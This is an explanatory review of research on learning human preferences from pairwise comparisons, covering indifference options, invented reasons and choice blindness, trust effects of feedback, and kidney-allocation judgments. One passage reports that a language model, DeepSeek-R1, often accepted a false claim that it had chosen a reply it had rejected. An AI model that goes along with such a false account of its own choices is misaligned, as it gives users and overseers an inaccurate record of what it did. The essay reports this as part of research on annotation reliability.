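Offering more "no preference" options changes people's answers but doesn't necessarily make them better. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three such options instead of one, the share of people choosing one of them for identical samples rose from about 30% to as much as 60%. "No preference" is the right answer for identical samples, but people who ignored the food and chose at random would show a similar rise, from 33% with one such option out of three to 60% with three out of five. Under the threshold rule, the extra options raised delta from 0.62 to 1.39, so a threshold learned with one set of options may not apply to another.

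Instructions can have a larger effect. Researchers sometimes use placebo pairs, which are two identical samples, to screen out people who report false preferences. This typically leaves 20–35% of the sample. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014) changed the instructions and questions so that they no longer nudged people towards a preference, and kept 80–90%. Tests with identical samples can't show whether the new wording also discouraged people from reporting small but real preferences.

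A follow-up question can separate two of the meanings without adding a button. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 people chips and fruit drinks that differed slightly in salt or sugar. Those who reported no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart. Some could and some couldn't, so "no preference" included people who tasted the difference but didn't mind it, as well as people who didn't taste it. The same question would help a robot, because only the first group's answers suggest that the feature has little weight.

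It is harder to tell when people report no preference to avoid thinking. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys and found that the least educated respondents were the most likely to choose "no opinion", which suggests that some people use it to avoid a demanding question. *Split-Sample Tests of "No Opinion" Responses in an Attribute-Based Choice Model* (Fenichel, Lupi and colleagues, 2009) found that offering several distinct "no opinion" answers may separate people who are avoiding effort from people who are indifferent. Neither the "I am not sure" label of 2016 nor the "cannot compare" label of 2017 separates these groups, because a bored person can truthfully choose either.

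Gerasimou's experiment gives the best evidence that a separate option to decline improves the other answers. Among people who could decline, 12.6% made choices that fitted a single ranking perfectly, compared with 3.6% of those who had to choose. To make the median person's choices fit a ranking, 6 would have to be removed in the first group and 10.5 in the second. Part of this difference is automatic, because people who can decline can skip the menus on which they would have chosen inconsistently. A learner would still benefit from fewer unreliable choices, but it would learn less about the trade-offs that people find hardest.

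Changing the wording has much less effect when a language model gives the answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models the coin flip, then replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar". The models rarely chose any of them. Developers who use language models instead of human annotators may therefore get a firm preference even for the pairs that people find hardest to choose between.

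## Whether people know why they chose

Asking people why they made a choice assumes that the reason they give produced the choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't know what produced it. In their view, people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause rather than by looking back at how they made it, so they are right only when that cause happens to be the real one.

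### Identical stockings

In one of their experiments, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, like the samples in taste researchers' placebo tests. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one gave its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

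In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the share of students giving the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Most students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

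Nisbett and Wilson picked these situations because they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also predicted that people would be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as a car's speed is. The side of the screen a video appears on is not a plausible cause, so a learner should vary the sides at random instead of relying on people to report the bias.

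### Reasons for choices people never made

The stockings experiment shows that people as a group left out a cause, but not that any one person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason, but for three pairs used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

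Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported afterwards are included. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a swap.

Some people justified the swapped photograph with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Independent raters rated the reasons for swapped choices as just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. A learner therefore can't filter out invented reasons by looking for hesitation or vagueness.

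The experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice they didn't make, but not that they also invent reasons for choices they did make. Johansson and colleagues mention that further conclusion only as a radical reading of their results. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), they present choice blindness as a way to continue the 1977 research, which they say nobody had taken up.

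### The same trick with AI replies

In *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), Wu tried the trick on people comparing replies from an AI assistant. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. After ten of the choices, they saw a new page with one reply, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the reply they had not selected.

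People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. The table shows what their written reasons referred to.

| Content of the reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that this is the wrong reply | 9% |
| Fits the reply the person chose | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped reply | 21% |
| Fits neither in particular, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

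One participant chose a reply that explained Lucifer's link with the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

When people missed the swap, 62% of the reasons that fitted one particular reply fitted the one they had originally chosen. Many reasons therefore still partly reflected the original choice. But more than a third of all the reasons contained nothing a learner could use. These shares are approximate because language models did most of the sorting and a second round of review moved 13 reasons out of the "swapped reply" group.

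Participants made the first choice themselves, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Many of the choices may have been close, as participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The page also hid the other reply, whereas professional labelling tools often keep both visible. Leaving both options on the screen, with the chosen one marked, would be an easy precaution when asking for reasons.

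Replacing people with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu also told 15 models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted this 1.5% of the time when its earlier explanation was still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time when it had given only a choice. Six models almost always detected the error in both cases.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a more basic problem, that annotators sometimes answer without having a preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. An annotator who had no preference can only invent a reason when asked for one.

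### When people do know

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon rejected the pessimistic view, writing in 1984 that verbal reports should "reassume their position as a rich source of data" (quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*). The best recent evidence for their view comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

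For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the home experiments had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants.

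People could have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, without any special insight. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer to guess the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that the choices alone don't reveal.

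These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. The homes and films came with a list of features, so the causes were noticeable and plausible, and nobody had to report an influence like position. The same was true of the 2018 driving study.

Nine ratings reproduced much of what the researchers had learned from 100 choices, which suggests that asking people for their weights directly could save a lot of time. But participants gave the ratings after making all the choices, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, so people without that practice might do worse. Reporting a general weight also differs from saying what decided a particular choice.

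Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted it. People's own ratings of how well they understood themselves didn't predict it either. A learner would therefore have to test each person's reasons instead of assuming they are as reliable as the average.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Giving reasons can also affect the preference they are supposed to explain. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating the jams, some students wrote why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated subject. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation between students' ratings and experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who gave no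 reasons and 0.11 for those who did.

A second experiment asked 243 students to choose college courses. Giving reasons and rating every feature of every course each led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler thought that explaining a preference can draw attention to the wrong features, while rating every feature can make the options seem more alike. The second effect could matter for robots that ask people to compare options one feature at a time.

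However, students may like different jams than experts do, so disagreeing with the experts isn't necessarily a mistake. The MIT Press Reader adds that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories of the taste may have blurred. Five people in an early version of the study gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

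Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, avoided the problem of expert taste by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. They showed 43 female students two art posters, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half wrote down what they liked and disliked about each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then picked a poster to take home while no one was watching.

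| | Wrote reasons | Wrote about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | −0.26 | +0.26 |

The satisfaction score combines answers to questions such as whether the student had hung the poster up, and a score of zero is roughly average. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of a Monet is hard to put into words, while a funny cat is easy to praise. People adopted the opinion their reasons implied, then returned to their usual taste once the reasons had faded. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93.

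If this explanation were complete, students who wrote reasons and still took an art poster would have been as satisfied as those who took one without writing reasons. Their average satisfaction was lower, at −0.10 compared with 0.23, but the groups are too small to say whether the difference is real. The effect on satisfaction also occurred mainly among students who had taken few art courses.

Direct replications of the jam and poster experiments by other laboratories are hard to find. A related claim is that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking, but the MIT Press Reader reports that an experiment with almost 400 people found no such advantage. Being distracted from a decision is different from not having to explain it, so this doesn't refute the poster result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on an experiment with 43 students.

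### Asking before or after the choice

A robot that asks for reasons before a choice may change the choice, as with the posters. Asking afterwards can't change the choice already made, but the person may just make up a justification. It also protects mainly the first few choices, because once people expect the question, they may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend.

The poster result complicates the 2018 driving study's finding that choices seemed more reliable when people also gave reasons. The students who wrote about posters would have looked reliable too, because their ratings closely matched their reasons, but they were less happy with the posters they took home. A learner can't determine from consistent answers alone whether giving reasons clarified a preference or temporarily replaced it.

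The risk probably depends on what the robot is learning. Wilson and colleagues expect little harm when there are few plausible reasons for liking an object, such as a can opener. People can easily explain why they prefer a faster delivery, but why a robot's movement looks graceful may be as hard to explain as why they like a Monet. Researchers could limit the risk by asking for reasons without warning, after a few randomly picked choices, and could check for it by seeing whether people who are never asked choose differently.

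### Testing a reason on new pairs

The most useful test of a reason is whether it predicts choices the person hasn't made yet. Suppose a passenger chooses trajectory A, which is one unit faster and one unit smoother than B, and says "speed". The passenger's weights might be 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on smoothness if the reason is right, and the reverse if it is wrong. The car can then show a new pair, again with differences of one unit and a noise coefficient of 1.

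| New pair | Chance of choosing the faster option if "speed" was right | Chance if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One option is faster, both are equally smooth | 69% | 55% |
| One option is faster, the other is smoother | 65% | 35% |

The first pair varies only the named feature, so it can show whether speed matters at all. But both passengers like speed to some extent, so both will usually choose the faster option. The second pair sets speed against the other possible reason, and its expected information gain is about four times as large (0.062 bits compared with 0.015). Researchers should use several pairs of each kind, because one noisy answer is weak evidence.

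These test pairs also teach the learner the weights directly, so testing every reason would remove most of the benefit of asking for reasons. It would be better to test a sample of each person's reasons and use the results to set that person's noise coefficient for reasons. If the reasons predict nothing, the coefficient should be close to zero, and the learner will ignore them.

A person's stated reason should also predict their new choices better than an outsider's guess does. Researchers could test this by adapting Morris and colleagues' comparison with observers, showing someone else the same pair and choice and asking them to guess the reason. If the guesses predict new choices equally well, asking the person who chose has not improved the predictions.

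Swapping the options, as in the choice blindness experiments, would test more directly whether a reason refers to the original choice. But it requires deceiving people, and it can change what the learner is trying to measure. Wu cites earlier work in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices.

People should also compare the new pairs some days later, without being asked for a reason. Someone who has just said "speed" may choose the faster option to stay consistent, or because giving the reason has temporarily made speed seem more important. In the poster experiment, the students' reasons would have predicted their choices well in a test on the same day, but that test would not have shown their lower satisfaction weeks later.

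## Whether answering richer questions changes trust

Asking people for reasons may change how much they trust a system, whether or not the reasons are accurate. In the 2018 driving study, Basu and colleagues found that people rated the car that asked for reasons as more trustworthy, but they had also seen it drive better. To separate the two influences, researchers can prepare a system's outputs in advance so that feedback doesn't affect its performance. Such experiments have found that giving feedback can lower or raise trust.

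### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people a simulated system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. One group deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the system learned from this between rounds. The other group only marked whether each result was right. Over three rounds of 30 images, the system's accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell regardless of what people did.

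People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving. However, they differed from the other group both in doing more work and in believing that the system was learning from them.

In a follow-up to their earlier study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two differences. They added a group that corrected boxes without expecting the system to learn, and one that only marked results but expected it to learn. They combined these with two groups from 2020, for a total of 107 people. Everyone saw a system that was right 80% of the time in every round.

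People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse, although correcting boxes explained only about 4% of the variation in answers. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who had been told about the updates only moderately believed this, giving an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment neither the corrections nor the belief had a significant effect on trust. The follow-up also reuses half of its groups, so it is not an independent replication. The 2020 finding on trust is therefore less secure than the finding that correcting errors makes a system look worse.

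### Sorting hockey from baseball

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) found that feedback could also raise trust. They asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email with a program that labelled each message "hockey" or "baseball". Some people gave the program no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and others named the three words that should matter most. Naming words is much like answering a reason question, because it tells the learner which features to use. Half of each group also saw highlights on the three words in the message that had most influenced the program.

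Each participant reviewed 20 emails. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the program would learn from it afterwards, but never showed them an updated version. One experiment used a weak program, which was right on 76.5% of test emails, and the other used a strong one, which was right on 94.4%. Each experiment had 180 participants, or about 30 per group. The table shows how many participants agreed, at least slightly, that they would trust the program to sort the emails.

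| Feedback | Weak, no highlights | Weak, highlights | Strong, no highlights | Strong, highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| Correcting labels | 73% | 38% | 70% | 77% |
| Naming words | 77% | 45% | 63% | 83% |

With the weak program, both kinds of feedback significantly raised trust, while the highlights lowered it. With the strong program, the effect of feedback depended on the highlights. People who named words trusted the program significantly less than people who gave no feedback when there were no highlights, and somewhat, but not significantly, more when there were.

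People who named words for the weak program trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it less accurate. Their trust may have reflected how well they expected the program to perform later, since 76% of them expected it to improve, compared with 47% of people who gave no feedback. Their optimism was reasonable, because when the researchers later applied the feedback, named words raised the weak program's accuracy to 86.2% on average. Corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. The strong program had little room to improve, and gained only 1.4 points from named words.

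### Why feedback can push trust either way

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the feedback has a right answer. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so redrawing it feels like correcting a faulty system's mistakes. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like adjusting the system to match one's own thinking.

Their 2026 paper includes two experiments on this idea, one with 144 online workers and one with 94 students. A program classified passages from textbooks as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some people gave it no feedback, some corrected its classifications, and some corrected its classifications and also changed the list of words. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. But the groups had only about 48 people in the first experiment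 and 31 in the second, so each experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

The distinction doesn't explain the email results. Changing a label from "hockey" to "baseball" also has a right answer, yet it raised trust in the weak program. Whether people could see what the system relied on may explain the results better. Everyone in the textbook experiments saw the highlighted words. In the email experiments, naming words lowered trust only in the strong program without highlights, and not among people who saw highlights. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that their face and textbook tasks differed in what people could see as well as in subjectivity.

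Trust may also depend on what people saw after giving feedback. People who corrected the face detector when its accuracy stayed at 80% saw 18 wrong results in 90 images, many of them after they had started correcting it. People who gave feedback on emails never saw whether it had worked, so the results couldn't disappoint them. But disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because trust in the 2020 study was lower even when the face detector improved.

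Errors probably affect trust more when people have to correct them. Redrawing a box takes longer than marking it wrong, and Honeycutt and colleagues think this makes the mistake easier to remember. Something similar may happen with robots. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which people trusted a robot less when it performed badly, and in one case also lost trust in their own teaching. To learn people's preferences from comparisons, a robot has to show them behaviour they may dislike. A passenger who has just watched 20 pairs of drives, some of them alarming, may trust the car less than its final driving deserves.

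Seeing the features a system uses can improve or worsen people's opinion of it, depending on whether the features look sensible. About 77% of the words people named for the weak email program were not among its top three, compared with 54% for the strong one. Among people who saw the weak program's highlights, 81% attributed their frustration rating to its poor quality, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. With the strong program, the highlights made people more likely to call it good enough. The fixed list in the 2018 driving study did not show how much weight the car gave each feature, so it could make the car seem thoughtful without revealing any odd weights.

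A feeling of control can raise trust without any change in performance. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study in which people who could adjust a system for recommending academic papers found the same recommendations more relevant. They also cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. In human groups, people trust a decision more when someone considers their views, and less when someone asks for their views and ignores them. If people notice that a learner asks for reasons and then discards them, they might trust it less than one that never asks.

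Effort is the hardest influence to isolate, because the groups that worked harder also saw more errors or had more control. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may resent giving detailed feedback if they don't understand why the system needs it, which would fit the drop in trust in the strong program. But answering more questions does not always feel like more work. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people work beside a virtual robot and rate whether it kept its distance. There was no clear difference in mental workload between people the system prompted, who gave about nine ratings each, and people who chose when to answer, who gave about five.

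### Relying on a system when it deserves it

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system performs well enough to justify it. Smith-Renner and colleagues measured only reported trust, as did Honeycutt and colleagues in 2020 and 2026, apart from asking people to estimate the system's accuracy. But the email experiments used programs of known quality, so we can check whether reported trust at least rose with accuracy.

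Among people who gave no feedback and saw no highlights, 90% trusted the strong program and 57% trusted the weak one. Among those who named words but saw no highlights, 63% trusted the strong program and 77% trusted the weak one. The groups were small, so this reversal could be chance, but chance does not easily explain why the 33-point gap disappeared. When people named words and also saw the highlights, the gap was 38 points. Asking for reasons without showing what the system has learned may therefore make it harder for people to tell a good system from a poor one.

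*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured reported trust by asking people how much they trusted a model, and reliance by counting how often they changed their own prediction to match the model's. People can score high on either measure when the model is wrong, so a test of whether trust is warranted also has to compare reliance with the model's performance.

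Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, came closest to such a test. They had 280 people teach an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board. They told participants how many points each ball and hazard was worth, so everyone knew what good play was. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves and the system proposed an updated agent. At the end, participants chose whether to play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them.

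In a group that had to accept every update, only 65% of the updates based on feedback improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. The other groups saw the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board where it had just given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on a board where the two agents' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board usually kept the worse agent, choosing correctly 42% of the time. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time. Yet people rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A demonstration can therefore make people feel that their teaching worked even when it made the agent worse.

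The board with the largest difference also led to better reliance. That group was the only one in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. This is good evidence that their reliance followed the agent's quality, although whether delegating was wise also depended on how well each person could play.

A robot learning from comparisons could not copy this method exactly, because the researchers used the true point values to find the most revealing board, and the robot is still trying to learn what the person values. It could use its current estimate of the weights, but if it had wrongly learned to ignore how close it came to other cars, it might never pick a road on which that mattered. Showing people several roads, including some picked at random, would be a sensible precaution.

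The study shows how to help people judge a system they have taught, but because every participant gave feedback, it can't show whether teaching the system changed their trust.

### What is known about robots and equal answers

Researchers rarely measure trust in robots that learn from human feedback. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025, all of which measured effects on both people and the robot, but only one measured trust. In that study, Schneider and Kummert (2021) reported that people found exercise robots more competent and trustworthy when the robots guided the personalisation than when the users did. Giving people more control therefore does not necessarily increase their trust.

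Recent experiments with comparisons have focused on ratings other than trust. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people made 40 comparisons in about 13 minutes to personalise a vibration signal, and rated their control over the system at 6.5 out of 7 and their workload at 3.7 out of 20. People can evidently feel in control without being asked for their reasons. *CRED* (2026), which tested robot arms and navigation, measured workload and how easy people found it to choose. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts rated comparing whole groups of behaviours as more efficient and useful than comparing pairs, but the sample was too small for a significant result.

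Favourable answers don't necessarily show trust either. In the experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, but they had little connection with how safe people later said they had felt. When people chose when to give a rating, 78% were positive, and the ratings reflected their sense of safety much better.

None of these studies measured whether an equal answer changes trust. It could raise trust or lower it. Someone who can't decide between two drives might feel that their uncertainty counts if the car has an "about equal" button. But the button doesn't show which features the car uses, and someone who presses it too often may end up with a car that has learned less and drives worse.

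An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same pairs of drives and giving only one group the button. If both groups then watched identical driving, any difference in their trust ratings would come from the button. In a second stage, each person's answers could train the car, and people could earn a bonus for deciding correctly when to let it drive. This would show whether the button also helped people rely on the car when its driving justified it.

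## Comparisons on a moral question: who should get a kidney

Most of the experiments so far concern tastes, such as how a car should drive. Researchers have also used comparisons to learn moral views, often by describing two patients and asking which one should get the only available kidney. The patients are invented, and most respondents have no stake in the outcome. The kidney studies use the same method as the car and robot studies, so they show which of its weaknesses matter more when a machine learns values.

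### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, with patients described by features such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Participants had to choose one patient from each pair, with no option to flip a coin or call the patients equal.

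The main study analysed 52 people. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on three hard pairs. In a smaller study with 19 people, the departure rate was 10% for the hardest pair. The abstract gives a wider range of 10–18%. These figures count departures from each person's usual answer. Two answers from the same person to the same hard pair would differ more often, about one time in five.

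Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On one hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were close. The Bradley-Terry rule predicts this pattern, so a learner with a suitable noise coefficient already allows for some of it. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person could pick a different patient each time and still have a stable view. Repeating the experiment with a coin-flip button would show how many of the changed answers came from indifference.

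A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, again with forced choices only. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models trained on the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers were least stable than for those whose answers were most stable.

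Some people in the follow-up relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they were working out what they cared about. A learner should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need data on people's reasoning. This supports asking people for their reasons, on grounds that the robot studies didn't provide.

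### What people said when asked why

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 to find out how people reach these decisions (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). Each person discussed which features should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices. Two of the pairs were hard ones from the 2024 study.

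Many of the explanations don't fit a weighted sum of features. Some people cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. Suppose having at least one dependant is worth 2 units of reward to someone, and further dependants add nothing. With a noise coefficient of 1 and all else equal, this person picks a patient with one dependant over a patient with none 88% of the time, and a patient with two over a patient with one 50% of the time. A learner with a single weight for the number of dependants, trained on equally many pairs of each kind, will predict that the person picks the patient with more dependants 69% of the time in both cases.

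Other people gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Two said that dependants mattered only if the dependants or the patient were young. One looked first at years of life gained, and considered dependants only if the patients would gain a similar number of years. Several ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in time on the waiting list. Some wanted to count past crimes or drinking against a patient regardless of how they affected the transplant's chance of success, while others thought this unfair.

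People also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some counted waiting time because it indicated how urgently a patient needed the kidney, some because the patient had suffered longer, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in order. These reasons lead to different choices when a new patient has only a year to live. One participant who valued waiting time said such a patient should go ahead of someone who had waited ten years but needed the kidney less. If people had to choose their reason from a fixed list, all three groups would choose "waiting time," so a learner would need their own words to tell the groups apart.

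A designer could add a feature such as "has any dependants" or "has less than a year to live", but would have to think of it first. Almost everyone in the interviews mentioned age without prompting, but it was not among the six features in the pairs. Four people said they needed more information to decide. Four changed their minds about a feature while talking, including one who had dismissed working hours and then used them as a sign of quality of life. So on moral questions, even the person answering may not have a complete list of the features that matter to them.

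These explanations come from only 20 people discussing three pairs each, and the reasons people give can be unreliable. A weighted sum may still predict choices reasonably well without describing how people made them. Keswani and colleagues did not fit any models to the interviews, so their study doesn't show how much accuracy a weighted sum would lose by leaving out the thresholds and exceptions.

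Some participants also cared how a system reaches its decisions. One worried that an AI would not share "my thought process". Although 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. They might therefore distrust a system even if it predicted their choices correctly.

### Flipping a coin on principle

The "flip a coin" answer in the survey by McElfresh and colleagues is also a way to allocate the kidney. Someone might choose it because the patients seem equal, because they want to avoid responsibility, or because giving both patients the same chance seems fair.

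McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They evidently saw the difference, but many seem to have thought it too small to decide who gets a kidney. A learner trained on the forced choices would give great weight to one drink a week.

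On one of the survey's 15 questions, 54 of 60 people picked the same patient when forced to choose. Among 62 others who could flip a coin, 35 did so, 22 picked that patient and 5 picked the other. The threshold rule can reproduce the second group's answers with a delta of 1.5 and a lead of 0.9 for the more popular patient. But with those values it predicts that 71% of people would pick that patient when forced to choose, and 90% did. This question had the most coin flips of the 15, so chance may account for some of the gap.

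A reward function that scores only the patients can't represent a preference for a fair chance. The expected reward of a coin flip is the average of the two patients' rewards, so it can never be higher than the reward of the better patient. A system that maximises reward will therefore give the kidney to the patient with the higher score, even if the difference is tiny. To represent a preference for a fair chance, the system would have to treat the coin flip as an option with its own value.

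A model can learn how often people flip a coin without learning when they do it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports training four language models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were to flip a coin. None of the models had chosen to flip a coin before this training, and afterwards they often did. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had. Part of this failure was unavoidable, because the models saw only the patients' details and people disagree about when a coin flip is appropriate.

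### Ties that hide two camps

Disagreement creates another problem when a learner pools answers from many people. Suppose ten people compare patient A, who would gain more years of life, with patient B, who has waited longer, and they split 5–5. All ten may value the patients equally and have picked at random, or they may firmly believe in different criteria, with five favoring years of life and five favoring waiting time.

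The table compares the two groups, assuming a noise coefficient of 1 and a lead of 4 units for each camp's preferred patient. In the last column, everyone's rating of patient A has risen by 1 unit.

| Group | Expected votes for A | Same answer when asked again | Expected votes for A after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten undecided people | 5 | 50% | 7.3 |
| Two camps of five | 5 | 96% | 5.2 |

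A learner that sees only the first vote will give A and B the same reward in both cases. It may then choose between them based on a minor feature, such as working hours, although everyone in the two camps cares far more about something else. Letting people answer that the patients are equal would help separate the groups, since undecided people would often give that answer and people in the camps rarely would. But the learner would lose this distinction if it counted each equal answer as half a vote for each patient and added up the votes.

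Something similar happened with one of the hard pairs in the 2024 study. Patient A would gain 10 years and had waited five, while patient B would gain 20 years and had waited three. The pooled vote was almost tied, at 52.9% to 47.1%, but people gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had picked at random, this figure would have been about 60%. So most people clearly favored one patient or the other, and the vote was close mainly because they disagreed about which.

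Modeling each person separately avoids mixing the answers of people who disagree. In their follow-up with 404 people, Keswani and colleagues predicted choices more accurately with a model for each person than with one language model trained on everyone's answers, although the models also differed in design. Even with separate models, someone still has to decide how to combine conflicting views to choose who gets the kidney.

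### What pairs can and cannot reveal

Two recent mathematical results explain more precisely what a learner can learn from pooled comparisons. The first, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), starts from the data instead of assuming that everyone shares a hidden reward function. The data give the rate at which each option wins in every pair that people have compared. Fitting the Bradley-Terry rule finds the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to these rates, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often.

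With unlimited data, a model will recover the real win rates exactly if some set of scores reproduces them all and the model can represent those scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such scores exist whenever the winning and losing options for a given question are generated independently of each other. A developer can arrange this by using one source of good replies and another of bad ones. When the data come from people who disagree, such scores may not exist.

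Suppose three people rank three patients as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2–1. No scores can reproduce this loop. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the patients identical scores, although nobody considers any two of them equal. If the data never compare A with C, the learner can fit the other two pairs perfectly, but it will then predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when C actually wins two times out of three.

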